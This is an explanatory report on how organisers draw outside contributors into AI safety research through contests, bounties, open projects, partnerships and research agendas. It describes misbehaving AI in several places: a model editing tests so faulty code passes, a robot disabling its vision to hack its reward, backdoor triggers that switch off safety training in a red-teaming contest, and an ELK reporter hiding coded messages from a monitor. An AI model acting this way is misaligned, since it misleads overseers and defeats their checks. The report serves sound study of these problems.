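# Outside contributors to AI safety research: contests, open projects and research partnerships

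## What outside contribution means and when it should help

AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a system acting against the people who run it. Its work ranges from testing models for dangerous abilities to drafting rules for the companies that build them.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting a system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. A model that can write excellent code but quietly edits the tests so that its faulty code passes is capable but misaligned.

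Much AI safety research happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and inside a few government bodies and non-profits. Nearly all of these organisations have also asked outsiders for help. In this report, the organiser is the body that invites, judges and pays for the work. An outside contributor is a person or team that the organiser does not employ, and a call is any public invitation to contribute.

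Calls for outside contributions differ mainly in what the organiser pays for and who carries the risk of failure. A prize contest pays for the best entries after the work is done, so most entrants are unpaid. A bounty is a standing offer to pay for each valid flaw or result that someone reports, with no ranking. An open-source project shares code or data under a public licence, and anyone may use it and propose changes, usually without pay. A research partnership gives outside researchers money, model access or staff time for a defined piece of work, which moves the risk to the organiser. In agenda-setting, an organisation publishes a list, report or statement of the problems it thinks matter and hopes that others will work on them, without any agreement that they will.

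Organisers have tried all five since 2015:

- July 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, awards about $7 million to 37 research teams, most of it from a gift by Elon Musk.
- June 2016: Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of five practical research problems.
- November 2017: Three members of the online alignment community open the AI Alignment Prize, a small contest for written work.
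- January 2022: The Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, offers prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), that is, getting a model to report what it knows.
- June 2022: The Inverse Scaling Prize opens, for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones.
- August 2023: More than 2,000 visitors to the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas take part in public red teaming (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave) of chatbots from eight companies.
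- December 2023: OpenAI announces $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman systems.
- May 2024: The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), releases Inspect, its software for testing models, under an open licence.
- August 2024: Anthropic offers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many topics.
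- July 2025: AISI opens the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research.
- February 2026: More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publish the second International AI Safety Report.

### Who solves a broadcast problem

The general case for outsiders comes from industrial research, where firms have sent problems to strangers for much longer than in AI safety. In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010) studied who wins contests that anyone may enter. They used data from InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly in 2001 and ran contests for other firms' laboratories.

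Scientists at the client firm worked with InnoCentive's staff to write a problem statement of two or three pages, which set the criteria for a solution, the deadline and the prize. Anyone could register and read an abstract, and those who accepted the confidentiality and intellectual property terms could read the full statement. Entrants did not see one another's work or know how many rivals they had. The client's scientists judged the entries without knowing who had sent them, and could pay one winner, several or none.

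The 166 problems came from 26 firms in ten countries. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases for years. The problems went out to as many as 80,000 registered solvers; 14,659 people opened at least one full problem statement and 993 submitted a solution. The firms declared 49 problems solved, or 29.5%, and paid 59 people. The average prize was just under $30,000. Solved problems received 16.8 entries on average and unsolved ones 7.0, but this is weak evidence that more entries produce more solutions, because easier problems probably attract more people.

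To find out who the winners were, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted and got 320 usable answers, 39 of them from winners. Respondents placed their problem on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant inside their field of expertise, 4 at its boundary and 7 outside it. Because people who choose to enter differ from people who don't, Jeppesen and Lakhani first modelled who, out of 12,786 people who had opened a problem, went on to submit. They then modelled who won among the submitters, correcting for that self-selection.

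Each step away from the solver's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. Being a woman, which the study used as a proxy for standing outside the scientific establishment, raised the probability of winning by 23.4%. Familiarity with similar problems made no detectable difference, but time spent did. Winners reported spending about 112 hours on average, and the rest about 33. In one case, a firm and its consultants could not explain a pathology found in a research programme, and a protein crystallographer solved it with methods that were routine in her field.

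The evidence for these results is thinner than their neat fit with the story of the gifted outsider might suggest. The 3.3% figure is significant only at the 10% level, and the p-value of the underlying coefficient rose to 0.11 when the analysis excluded team entries. The gender result rests on seven winning women. Respondents rated the problem's distance from their own field at 2.9 on average, which is short of the field's boundary, and 65% held doctorates. Nearly three quarters of the winners adapted a solution that they or somebody else had already developed. The typical successful outsider therefore seems to have been a trained specialist from a nearby area who adapted an existing solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn against reading more into the finding, since people who felt very far from a problem never entered, and they suspect that success falls off again at greater distances.

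The setting also suited outsiders unusually well. The firms could recognise a good answer, and because they had already failed to solve the problems themselves, they could easily judge the counterfactual value of a contribution (what it adds beyond what the organiser would have had anyway). Outsiders did most of the work, spending some 420 hours on a typical problem, mostly unpaid, based on the study's rough averages of 43 hours an entry and ten entries a problem. An organiser in chemistry can ignore that time, but AI safety is a small field where many entrants would otherwise be doing similar research, so a contest takes time away from that research.

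### Diverse groups against strong groups

Part of the theory behind that study comes from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which found that a team picked at random from a large pool did better than a team of the individually best solvers. Diversity here means differences in how people represent a problem and search for answers. It does not necessarily mean differences of race, gender or age, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*.

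The main evidence is a simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues rebuilt in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). A problem is a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random height from 1 to 100, and higher is better. Each solver has three numbers between 1 and 12. A solver with the numbers (12, 4, 5) checks the position 12 steps ahead and moves there if it is higher, then tries 4 steps, then 5, and keeps cycling until none of the three helps. In a group, the solvers take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Over 1,000 random rings, a group of nine solvers picked at random reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for a group of the nine best individual solvers, and the random group did better 97.6% of the time. The best individuals on any one ring tend to have the same numbers, so they get stuck in the same places.

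Hong and Page added a theorem. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, set out its assumptions in full, including several that the original left implicit:

- All solvers agree on the value of every possible answer. The number of answers is finite, no two have the same value, and exactly one is best.
- No solver ever makes an answer worse, and a second try by the same solver changes nothing.
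- Every solver fails to reach the best answer from at least one starting point.
- For every answer short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can improve on it.
- One solver has a higher average than all the others.
- Solvers work in turn on a shared answer until nobody can improve it.
- The pool holds unlimited identical copies of each solver.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N ≥ N₁, such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn solvers outperforms a group made up of the N₁ best individuals from a random pool of N.

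Romaniega gives a small example with four answers, a, b, c and d, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. Solver 1 turns a into b and c into d. Solver 2 turns b into c, and Solver 3 turns a into b. Averaged over the four starting points, Solver 1 scores 0.75 and the others 0.69 each. Ten copies of Solver 1 still score 0.75, because every copy gets stuck at b. If all three solvers take turns, they reach d from any starting point. From a, Solver 1 moves to b, Solver 2 to c, and Solver 1 to d. Solver 3 adds nothing, even though it is different from the others. The whole gain comes from one solver that can move where the best solver cannot, and Romaniega takes this to be the theorem's real content.

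The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, had already argued that the theorem is trivial once corrected. The published version was false because it lacked the condition that no two answers have equal value, and she gave a counterexample. To see why the corrected version is trivial, suppose the pool has six solvers and a die picks among them. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six, who together always find the best answer. If the die is instead thrown 10,000 times and only the best fifty picks are kept, all fifty will be copies of the same top solver and will get stuck wherever one copy does. Employers don't choose among many copies of the same few people, so Thompson concluded that the theorem has no bearing on hiring.

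She also objected to the simulation. She reran it with groups built to differ from one another as much as possible, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributed the benefit to randomness, which computer scientists have long known improves search algorithms.

Defenders of the result have answered her on several points. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but granted that her discussion of randomisation had considerable value. Singer, in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argued that diversity is the cause and that it should be measured more carefully. Grim and colleagues point out that the missing condition is easy to add and that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. The second point seems to refute the strong form of the randomness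 claim. The complaint about clones still applies to the theorem, but the simulation never needed clones.

A more useful criticism is that the result depends on the kind of problem. Doing well on one random ring doesn't predict doing well on the next, so Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" solvers are better described as the luckiest. When they smoothed the rings so that neighbouring positions had similar heights, skill carried over from one problem to the next, and groups of experts typically beat the more diverse groups. Research on people has found something similar. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier work in which ability tended to matter more than diversity on hard technical or mathematical problems. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski go further, concluding from their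 own replication that the Hong-Page models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

Outsiders probably help most when the in-house team keeps getting stuck in the same place and a good record in the field is a poor guide to who will solve the next problem. Some foundational questions in alignment seem to meet both conditions, but tuning a well-understood training method probably doesn't.

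The solvers in the simulation also hand their work to each other, which entrants in a prize contest never do, so the result is more relevant to open-source projects than to contests. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared the two arrangements directly. In one, each person built on a predecessor's solution. In the other, people worked alone and the best solution counted. Which arrangement did better depended on the combination of the solvers' skill and the problem's complexity.

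### The arithmetic of picking a winner

A contest works by drawing many entries and keeping the best, so its value depends on how many entries arrive and how well the judges can tell them apart. Suppose that true quality and judges' scores are jointly normal with correlation r, both measured in standard deviations from the average entry. An entry that scores s standard deviations above average then has an expected quality of r × s. If m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, it follows that

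expected quality of the top-scored entry = r × m(n).

The expected maximum grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten draws to 2.51 for a hundred and 2.75 for two hundred. With ten entries judged at r = 0.6, the expected winner is therefore 0.6 × 1.54, or about 0.92, standard deviations above the average entry. With two hundred entries judged at r = 0.3, it is 0.3 × 2.75, or about 0.82, standard deviations above. At r = 0.3, the organiser would need more than 500 entries to match the expected winner from ten entries judged at r = 0.6.

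Judging tends to get worse as entries pile up, because reviewers have limited time. Suppose quality and reading errors are normally distributed, one quick reading has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, errors are independent between readings, and the organiser has time for 200 readings. If each of 200 entries gets one reading, the top-rated entry will on average be 0.82 standard deviations better than the mean entry. The figure rises to about 1.25 with twenty readings for each of ten entries, and about 1.32 with ten readings for each of twenty entries. A quick first screening that saves the careful readings for a shortlist should do better still. Publicity usually costs less than good judging, so organisers will be tempted to spend on publicity instead.

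All of this assumes that entries are independent. If entrants have read the same papers, or asked the same language model for ideas, the quality of their entries will be correlated and the best will not be far above the rest. With perfect judging and a correlation of 0.5 between the qualities of any two entries, the expected maximum is √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71, times what it would be for independent entries. Two hundred entries then have the same expected maximum as about 24 independent ones. Noisy judging increases the loss because the judges' errors obscure small differences in quality. At r = 0.3, the same two hundred entries are equivalent to about eight independent ones. This loss is probably the best argument for seeking out people from neighbouring fields, and the argument doesn't depend on a theorem about diversity.

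Assuming a normal distribution may underestimate the value of large calls. If one research idea in a thousand is worth more than all the others combined, extra entries are worth more than the formula implies, provided someone recognises the good one, which is the main difficulty. *The more the merrier?*, a study of group decisions on strategic problems, found that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right.

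### Why safety is harder to open up

Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that buying solutions from strangers requires a clear problem statement and a criterion for success. They give the example of the British Parliament, which in 1714 offered a prize of up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea. A clockmaker won it with a method that Isaac Newton had ruled out, which was possible because a voyage could show whether his clock kept time.

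Many safety questions have no comparable test. A method for making a model honest may pass every test its inventor can think of because the model has learned what testers look for. Judges then have to rely on how convincing the write-up is, and r drops to the range where extra entries hardly help. Some safety work is easier to judge. Judges can test whether a jailbreak works, and a counterexample can refute a proposed method even when nobody could have certified the method as sound.

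Access is the next obstacle. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an online essay, says that the large AI labs hold most of the physical and intellectual infrastructure and that growing secrecy limits their work with outsiders. Open weights, which are published model parameters that anyone can run and modify, have eased the problem, but they don't let outsiders examine an unreleased model or the training of a closed one. The essay also argues that the labs' access schemes and fellowships can push outside researchers towards the labs' way of framing problems. If so, an organiser who gives outsiders access may also weaken the different perspective that made them worth asking.

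The answers themselves can also be dangerous. A working method for getting weapons advice out of a model helps attackers as well as defenders, and research that makes models easier to control can also make them more capable. InnoCentive handled secrecy by contract, and firms gave up any right to use the entries they rejected. That is fair to entrants when the subject is a food-grade polymer, but in a contest to attack a deployed model, each losing entrant keeps an attack that may still work.

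Another reason to involve outsiders is that a company's claim about the safety of its own product is more credible when someone with no stake in the product has checked it. The difficulties above don't apply here, because independence doesn't require many entries or an unusual thinker.

The table matches each form of call to the problems it suits.

| Form | Is an answer cheap to check? | Does the work need model access? | How long does it take? | Could the result do harm? |
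|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest | It should be; if not, the judges need many hours per entry | Preferably none, or open weights only | Weeks to months | Best where the risk is low, since losers keep their entries |
| Bounty | Yes: someone else can reproduce the flaw or cannot | Yes, though an ordinary user's access is often enough | Hours to weeks per report, while the offer stays open | Often, so reports should go to the organiser in private |
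| Open-source project | Yes, through automated tests and code review | Seldom more than contributors already have | Months to build, years to maintain | Risk must be low, because anyone can copy the work |
| Research partnership | Not necessarily; experts can judge progress as it goes | Often, and access may be the main thing on offer | Months to years | A contract can restrict who sees the results |
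| Agenda-setting | No; the only test is what others go on to work on | No, though knowledge of current models helps | Months to write, years to take effect | Rarely, unless the text describes an attack in detail |

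## Setting a shared agenda: problem lists, expert meetings and joint reports

Agenda-setting is usually the cheapest form of call, because the organiser doesn't pay anyone to do the research. Most of the effort goes into preparation, because an outsider can't start work on a worry like "AI might cause accidents" until somebody has explained where the difficulty lies, which fixes fail and what would count as progress.

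### Turning a worry into a problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, did this for accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Much of the public discussion at the time dwelt on superintelligent machines with badly specified goals, and Amodei and colleagues thought this led to speculation that lacked precision. They looked instead for problems that researchers could already run experiments on, and explained all five with the same imaginary office-cleaning robot:

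- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it can't ask the staff about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in a socket.
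- **Distributional shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the system the wrong goal. Scalable oversight covers cases where the designer can judge whether the goal is met, but can't practically check often. In the remaining two problems, the goal is right but the way the system learns causes trouble.

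Each problem also came with attempted solutions and suggested experiments, which give newcomers a starting point. For side effects, the obvious fix is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start. A robot trained that way would also resist changes made by anyone else. It seems better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is holding a heavy box.

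AISI wrote the agenda for the Alignment Project, its international grant fund, for people further from the field. The agenda, *Our priority research areas*, has two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI sorts the open questions by academic discipline and tells readers to skip to their own. Nearly every problem has a summary, a reason it matters, example subproblems and a reading list.

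One entry in AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from a result that many economists will know. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker could do, a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of output, gives the employer the best guarantee. Suppose the share is 30%, and the employer knows of one action that produces 100 at a cost to the worker of 10. That action leaves the worker with 30 − 10 = 20, so the worker will choose an unknown action only if it pays at least 20. Output must then be at least 66.7, and the employer keeps at least 46.7 of it.

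The guarantee assumes that no available action can do the employer severe harm. Suppose the worker could also take an action that costs them nothing and has an even chance of producing 200 or losing 1,000. If success pays the worker 60 and pay can't fall below zero, the worker expects 0.5 × 60 = 30 and prefers the gamble, while the employer expects to lose 430. AISI doesn't want to assume that an AI system has no such actions, so it asks what the best mechanism is when reducing the risk of harm also makes the system less useful. An economist can start working on that question without knowing how to train a language model.

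AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists questions for mathematicians and computer scientists that are often narrower still. Several concern debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue and a human judges. In one version, a "prover" splits a claim into smaller claims and an "estimator" assigns probabilities to them. The existing proof needs an estimator whose running time grows exponentially. AISI suspects that this is unavoidable and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

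Judges can check an answer to that question, which is rare in AI safety, but the question is far removed from real systems. A better theorem about debate wouldn't show that the method works with human judges, whose systematic errors AISI lists as a separate major problem. The entry on entirely new approaches to alignment, where fresh ideas might matter most, has no subproblems.

### Who takes part, and what happens to disagreement

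A paper with few authors needs no procedure for dissent, because people who disagree don't sign it. They can write their own, as Raji and Dobbe did with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), first presented at a workshop in 2020. Raji and Dobbe matched three of the original paper's five problems with real cases and looked for difficulties that existing frameworks handled badly.

Deborah Raji later helped to prepare a meeting with a rival agenda, the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held it in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that a working group of twelve first spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper, though Mozilla's list of participants marks sixteen people as members.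 At the meeting, more than 45 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments worked in five tracks: gaps in existing lists of harms, safety tools for open models, filters for harmful content, AI agents, and public participation.

Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, a summary of the discussions, attributes most points to "participants" in general. Near the end, it attributes concerns about national security and military uses to "some participants". Readers can't tell how many people held a view or who opposed it.

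*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft that an eight-member committee compiled from the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other sources, including the published priorities of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and AISI. The committee sent the draft to every participant in a conference on 26 April 2025, which drew more than 100 people from 11 countries. Several rounds of written and in-person comments followed. Contributors spoke for themselves rather than for their employers.

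Rival companies and countries could agree on a text because much of it concerns what the organisers call areas of mutual interest. Boeing and Airbus compete, but both gain from sharing safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. The procedure probably also helped, since revising towards "broad consensus" tends to remove disputed points, and the published account of the process mentions no way to register dissent.

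*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, kept the same method and enlarged the committee to 14 members. The meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries. Because incidents had kept growing despite prevention efforts, the new edition has a separate section on societal resilience, which covers how society prepares for and responds to failures and misuse.

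The International AI Safety Report gives governments a formal role. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the Singapore committee, to chair it after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN as having nominated its advisory panel. The United States is not among them. Specialists comment on early drafts. The panel then comments on a combined draft, as do a group of senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations, and the writers adopt the comments they think appropriate.

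The procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) also cover dissent. The Chair seeks consensus within the panel and decides when there is none. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The government wrote these rules for the first report. Its page on the panel, updated in July 2025, still listed them and also announced the second report.

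| Document | Who chose the participants? | What happened to disagreement? | What came out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems* | The authors themselves | Critics published separately | Five problems with suggested experiments |
| Columbia Convening | The two hosts | The summary reports views without names or numbers | A research agenda, a map of safety tools and a roadmap for content filters |
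| Singapore Consensus | The conference organisers | Revision towards points of broad consensus | A list of research priorities, updated after a year |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international bodies nominated the panel; the Chair appointed the writers | The Chair decides; panel members may add a note | A review of the evidence and its gaps, with no policy recommendations |

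### Whether agendas direct research

*Concrete Problems* has had the clearest influence on later writing. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and uses its five problems to organise a section on AI safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still presents the paper's grouping of these problems eight years on, next to a newer list. Scalable oversight is central to AISI's agenda, but there the term mostly covers behaviour that people can't judge efficiently, which is a harder case than the paper's example of the robot and the stray phone.

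Researchers' use of a problem list's vocabulary is weak evidence that the list influenced them, because they may cite it and still do what they would have done anyway. Amodei and colleagues noted that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. If their list redirected anyone, the effect should be easiest to find in work on side effects and reward hacking, which a count of citations to the whole paper doesn't separate from work on the other problems.

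François and colleagues, who took part in the Columbia Convening, write that their recommendations informed the French government's AI Action Summit of February 2025. This is plausible, since the summit co-sponsored the meeting and France's minister for AI gave the closing remarks. But a government that co-sponsors a meeting is already interested in the subject, and its interest, even if reflected in the summit programme, does not show that researchers changed what they do.

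The Singapore organisers claim less, saying in the executive summary of the 2026 Consensus that they hope it can inform research funding, and naming no funder or project that acted on the 2025 edition. Even a close match between their list and later research would be hard to interpret, because they compiled the list partly from the priorities of large labs and AISI, which would probably have worked on many of the same topics without it.

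The International AI Safety Report can reach governments through its panel members, who agree to promote its findings at home, according to the UK government's list of members. Its most visible effect on research priorities is the Singapore Consensus, which borrows the report's structure and some of its content.

Specific requests are easier to follow up. Gil and Selman (2019), in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, asked for national research centres with decade-long funding for about 100 academics, 200 engineers and 500 students, and anyone can later check whether the government built them. There is no comparable way to check whether "harder cyber capability evaluations", one of the Singapore priorities, received more attention because it was listed.

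The Alignment Project comes closest to directing research, because AISI's agenda also describes what the fund will pay for. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to fit their proposals to it, but it is unclear how many changed their plans and how many only redescribed them in the agenda's terms. An organiser could learn a lot by asking on the application form whether each applicant had worked on the problem before reading the agenda. The answers would not be fully reliable, since applicants want the money, but they would be easy to collect.

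### Whose agenda it is

An agenda may reflect little more than whom the conveners already know. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), the proceedings of the first Columbia Convening, has sixteen authors, eight of whom also attended the second convening. Six of the eight were affiliated with the hosts, Columbia and Mozilla, or with Mozilla's offshoot Mozilla.ai, which explains much of the overlap.

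A bigger concern is that the hosts already favoured openness. They launched the series in October 2023 with an open letter, eventually signed by more than 1,800 people, which called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. The second meeting concluded that openness can improve safety. A meeting organised around that idea was a poor test of it, though the idea may well be true.

The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report also involve some of the same people. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang are senior advisers to the report and members of the 2026 Singapore committee. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Consensus, also worked on the report. Agreement between the two documents therefore counts for less than agreement between two independent sources, for the same reason that correlated entries add little to a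 contest. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field. Dawn Song, for example, attended the Columbia meeting and sits on the Singapore committee.

Conveners have mostly responded by admitting the bias. François and colleagues accept that existing lists of harms probably overrepresent the views of AI developers. They still started from those lists because they were writing for developers, and they proposed some of the omitted risks for further research. Mozilla adds that large companies and governments dominate the debate, so a meeting that includes other people can contribute something.

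AISI warns readers not to treat the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance, because much of the variation reflects what its staff and collaborators had worked on. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the launch post, cites the many alignment questions about scalable oversight and debate as an example. According to *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, a version for an online forum, AISI deliberately chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates. AISI also accepts proposals on unlisted problems and points applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research. Pointing applicants to other lists is probably the most useful of these measures, since it takes almost no effort and doesn't depend on AISI noticing its own blind spots.

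Inviting additions to the list helps only if the invitation reaches a wide audience. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked a mailing list on "guaranteed safe AI" for problems to present at an alignment theory conference. The people most likely to see the message were already in the field, and an archived copy of the thread shows 24 views.

When governments nominate experts, the convener no longer chooses everyone involved. In the International AI Safety Report, however, the nominees advise and comment, while the Chair appoints the writers and settles the final wording, so nomination broadens who reviews the report more than who writes it.

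## Running prize contests for ideas and test sets

A prize contest gives outsiders more reason to work on a problem than a published agenda does, because it offers a deadline and a chance to win money. It also requires the organiser to say what would count as a good answer. The organiser states the problem, fixes the winning condition, sets the prizes, gives feedback before the deadline, judges the entries and publishes the results. The early steps matter most, because careful judging can't make up for entrants misunderstanding the problem.

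### Stating the problem

The AI Alignment Prize had hardly any problem statement. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it with money from Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It aimed to encourage better work in the area, according to the online forum LessWrong. An open call allows ideas that nobody thought to request, but the judges then have to compare entries with little in common. The last round's winners included a method for penalising an AI system's side effects and a series of essays on agents that are part of the world they reason about.

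Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, chose a narrower subject for its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023. It wanted new considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) needed far more explanation. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) pointed entrants to a technical report on the problem. The standard example is a diamond in a room, watched by a camera. An AI model, the predictor, has learned to predict what the camera will show next. Before taking the diamond, a thief covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in the room. The video looks normal to a person, but the predictor may have represented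 the theft internally. ARC wants to train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

Two kinds of reporter would give the same answers in training. A "direct translator" reports the information in the predictor, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the video would believe. People can only supply training answers for cases they understand, and in those cases both reporters are right. Once the screen goes up, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers that it's still there. Ordinary training would tend to favour the human simulator if it were much simpler and faster to run. Contestants had to describe a training method that would produce the direct translator even in that case.

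Other contests had goals that could be stated in a sentence. The Inverse Scaling Prize, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), sought tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Entrants submitted a dataset of at least 300 examples, results on the public GPT-3 models and an argument for why the task mattered.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest whose organizers already knew the answers. They had planted a different backdoor in each of five copies of a small open-weights model. Each backdoor was a secret string that switched off the model's safety training when a user added it to any question. For each model, teams had to find a string that made its answers as harmful as possible.

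The AI Cyber Challenge was much larger. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges in the final, and the organisers had planted 63 flaws in the 48 challenges they scored.

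A precise problem is easier to enter and to judge, but solving it can fail to address the concern behind the contest. The two best teams in the backdoor competition compared the five models with one another and looked for word fragments whose internal representation had shifted unusually far. This worked because all five models came from the same base model and had different backdoors. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer checking a real model is unlikely to have several such models to compare it with. The method would therefore probably not help much in the situation that motivated the contest.

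### Fixing the winning condition

Every strategy ARC had thought of for solving ELK had failed in some imaginable case, so it could not expect to pay anyone if it offered a prize only for a solution. Instead, it offered at least $5,000 for any proposal that handled every counterexample it had listed, so that finding a counterexample to the proposal required a new assumption about the world. ARC listed nine difficult features that the world might have, including that a thief might tamper with the camera so thoroughly that no later check would reveal anything wrong.

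The largest group of winning proposals suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answers whenever two videos look the same, while a direct translator's answers depend on what really happened. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) gives a counterexample in which the reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers then vary a great deal without being any more honest. This counterexample was already on the list, so the best proposals of this type earned only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

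A better version rewards the reporter based on how well a second AI, which sees only the reporter's answers, can guess the predictor's internal state. Random stories no longer help much. But the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle, and the second AI could learn to read it. ARC thought such ways to hide a code were essentially always available, so it again gave only an honourable mention.

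Some entrants closed off these hiding places by allowing only short, mutually consistent answers. To defeat that version, ARC had to assume that the video leaves enough details of the world unsettled for a consistent set of answers to carry a hidden message. One of those details is whether anybody has tampered with the camera, so the reporter might answer this question, the most important one, in whatever way best encoded the message. ARC considered its extra assumption substantial and awarded prizes to these entrants.

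The rule gave ARC a way to judge entries in a field where nobody can certify a solution. A winning proposal had forced ARC to make a more pessimistic assumption, but ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could carry out the hidden-message trick efficiently, and it didn't know whether the worst cases it imagined would come up in practice. A prize was therefore evidence that the entrant understood the problem, but only weak evidence of how the method would perform on a real model.

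Contests for test sets and software can use measurements instead, but then entrants can win by exploiting the measurement. McKenzie and colleagues dealt with two ways of doing this. An entrant might choose, deliberately or by accident, examples that GPT-3 happened to get wrong, so the organisers also ran a held-out test, using private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants couldn't see while preparing their entries. An entrant could also submit wrong answers. If the answers to a set of true-or-false questions were swapped, larger models would almost certainly score worse, because they would give the correct answer more often. The organisers had crowd workers answer at least 50 examples from each winning task, and agreement with the entrants' answers ranged from 98% to 100%.

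The AI Cyber Challenge scored each result by an estimate of how much time it would save a software developer. A working repair earned up to six points, and an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to two. Correctly grouping the findings about one flaw earned up to seven points, but a wrong grouping could lose as many because it would mislead a developer. Late submissions lost up to half their value. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. A team that was right 90% of the time on a challenge lost almost nothing, while one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Theori, a security company, would have placed second without this penalty, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

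### Setting the prizes

In *From Announcement: AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported that the first round of the AI Alignment Prize drew more than 40 entries, far more than they had hoped for, and they tripled the planned payout of $5,000. The number of entries held up for another round and then fell sharply. The table uses LessWrong's figures, which add up to $60,000, although the same page gives the total as $50,000.

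| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: November to December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2: January to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3: April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4: July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

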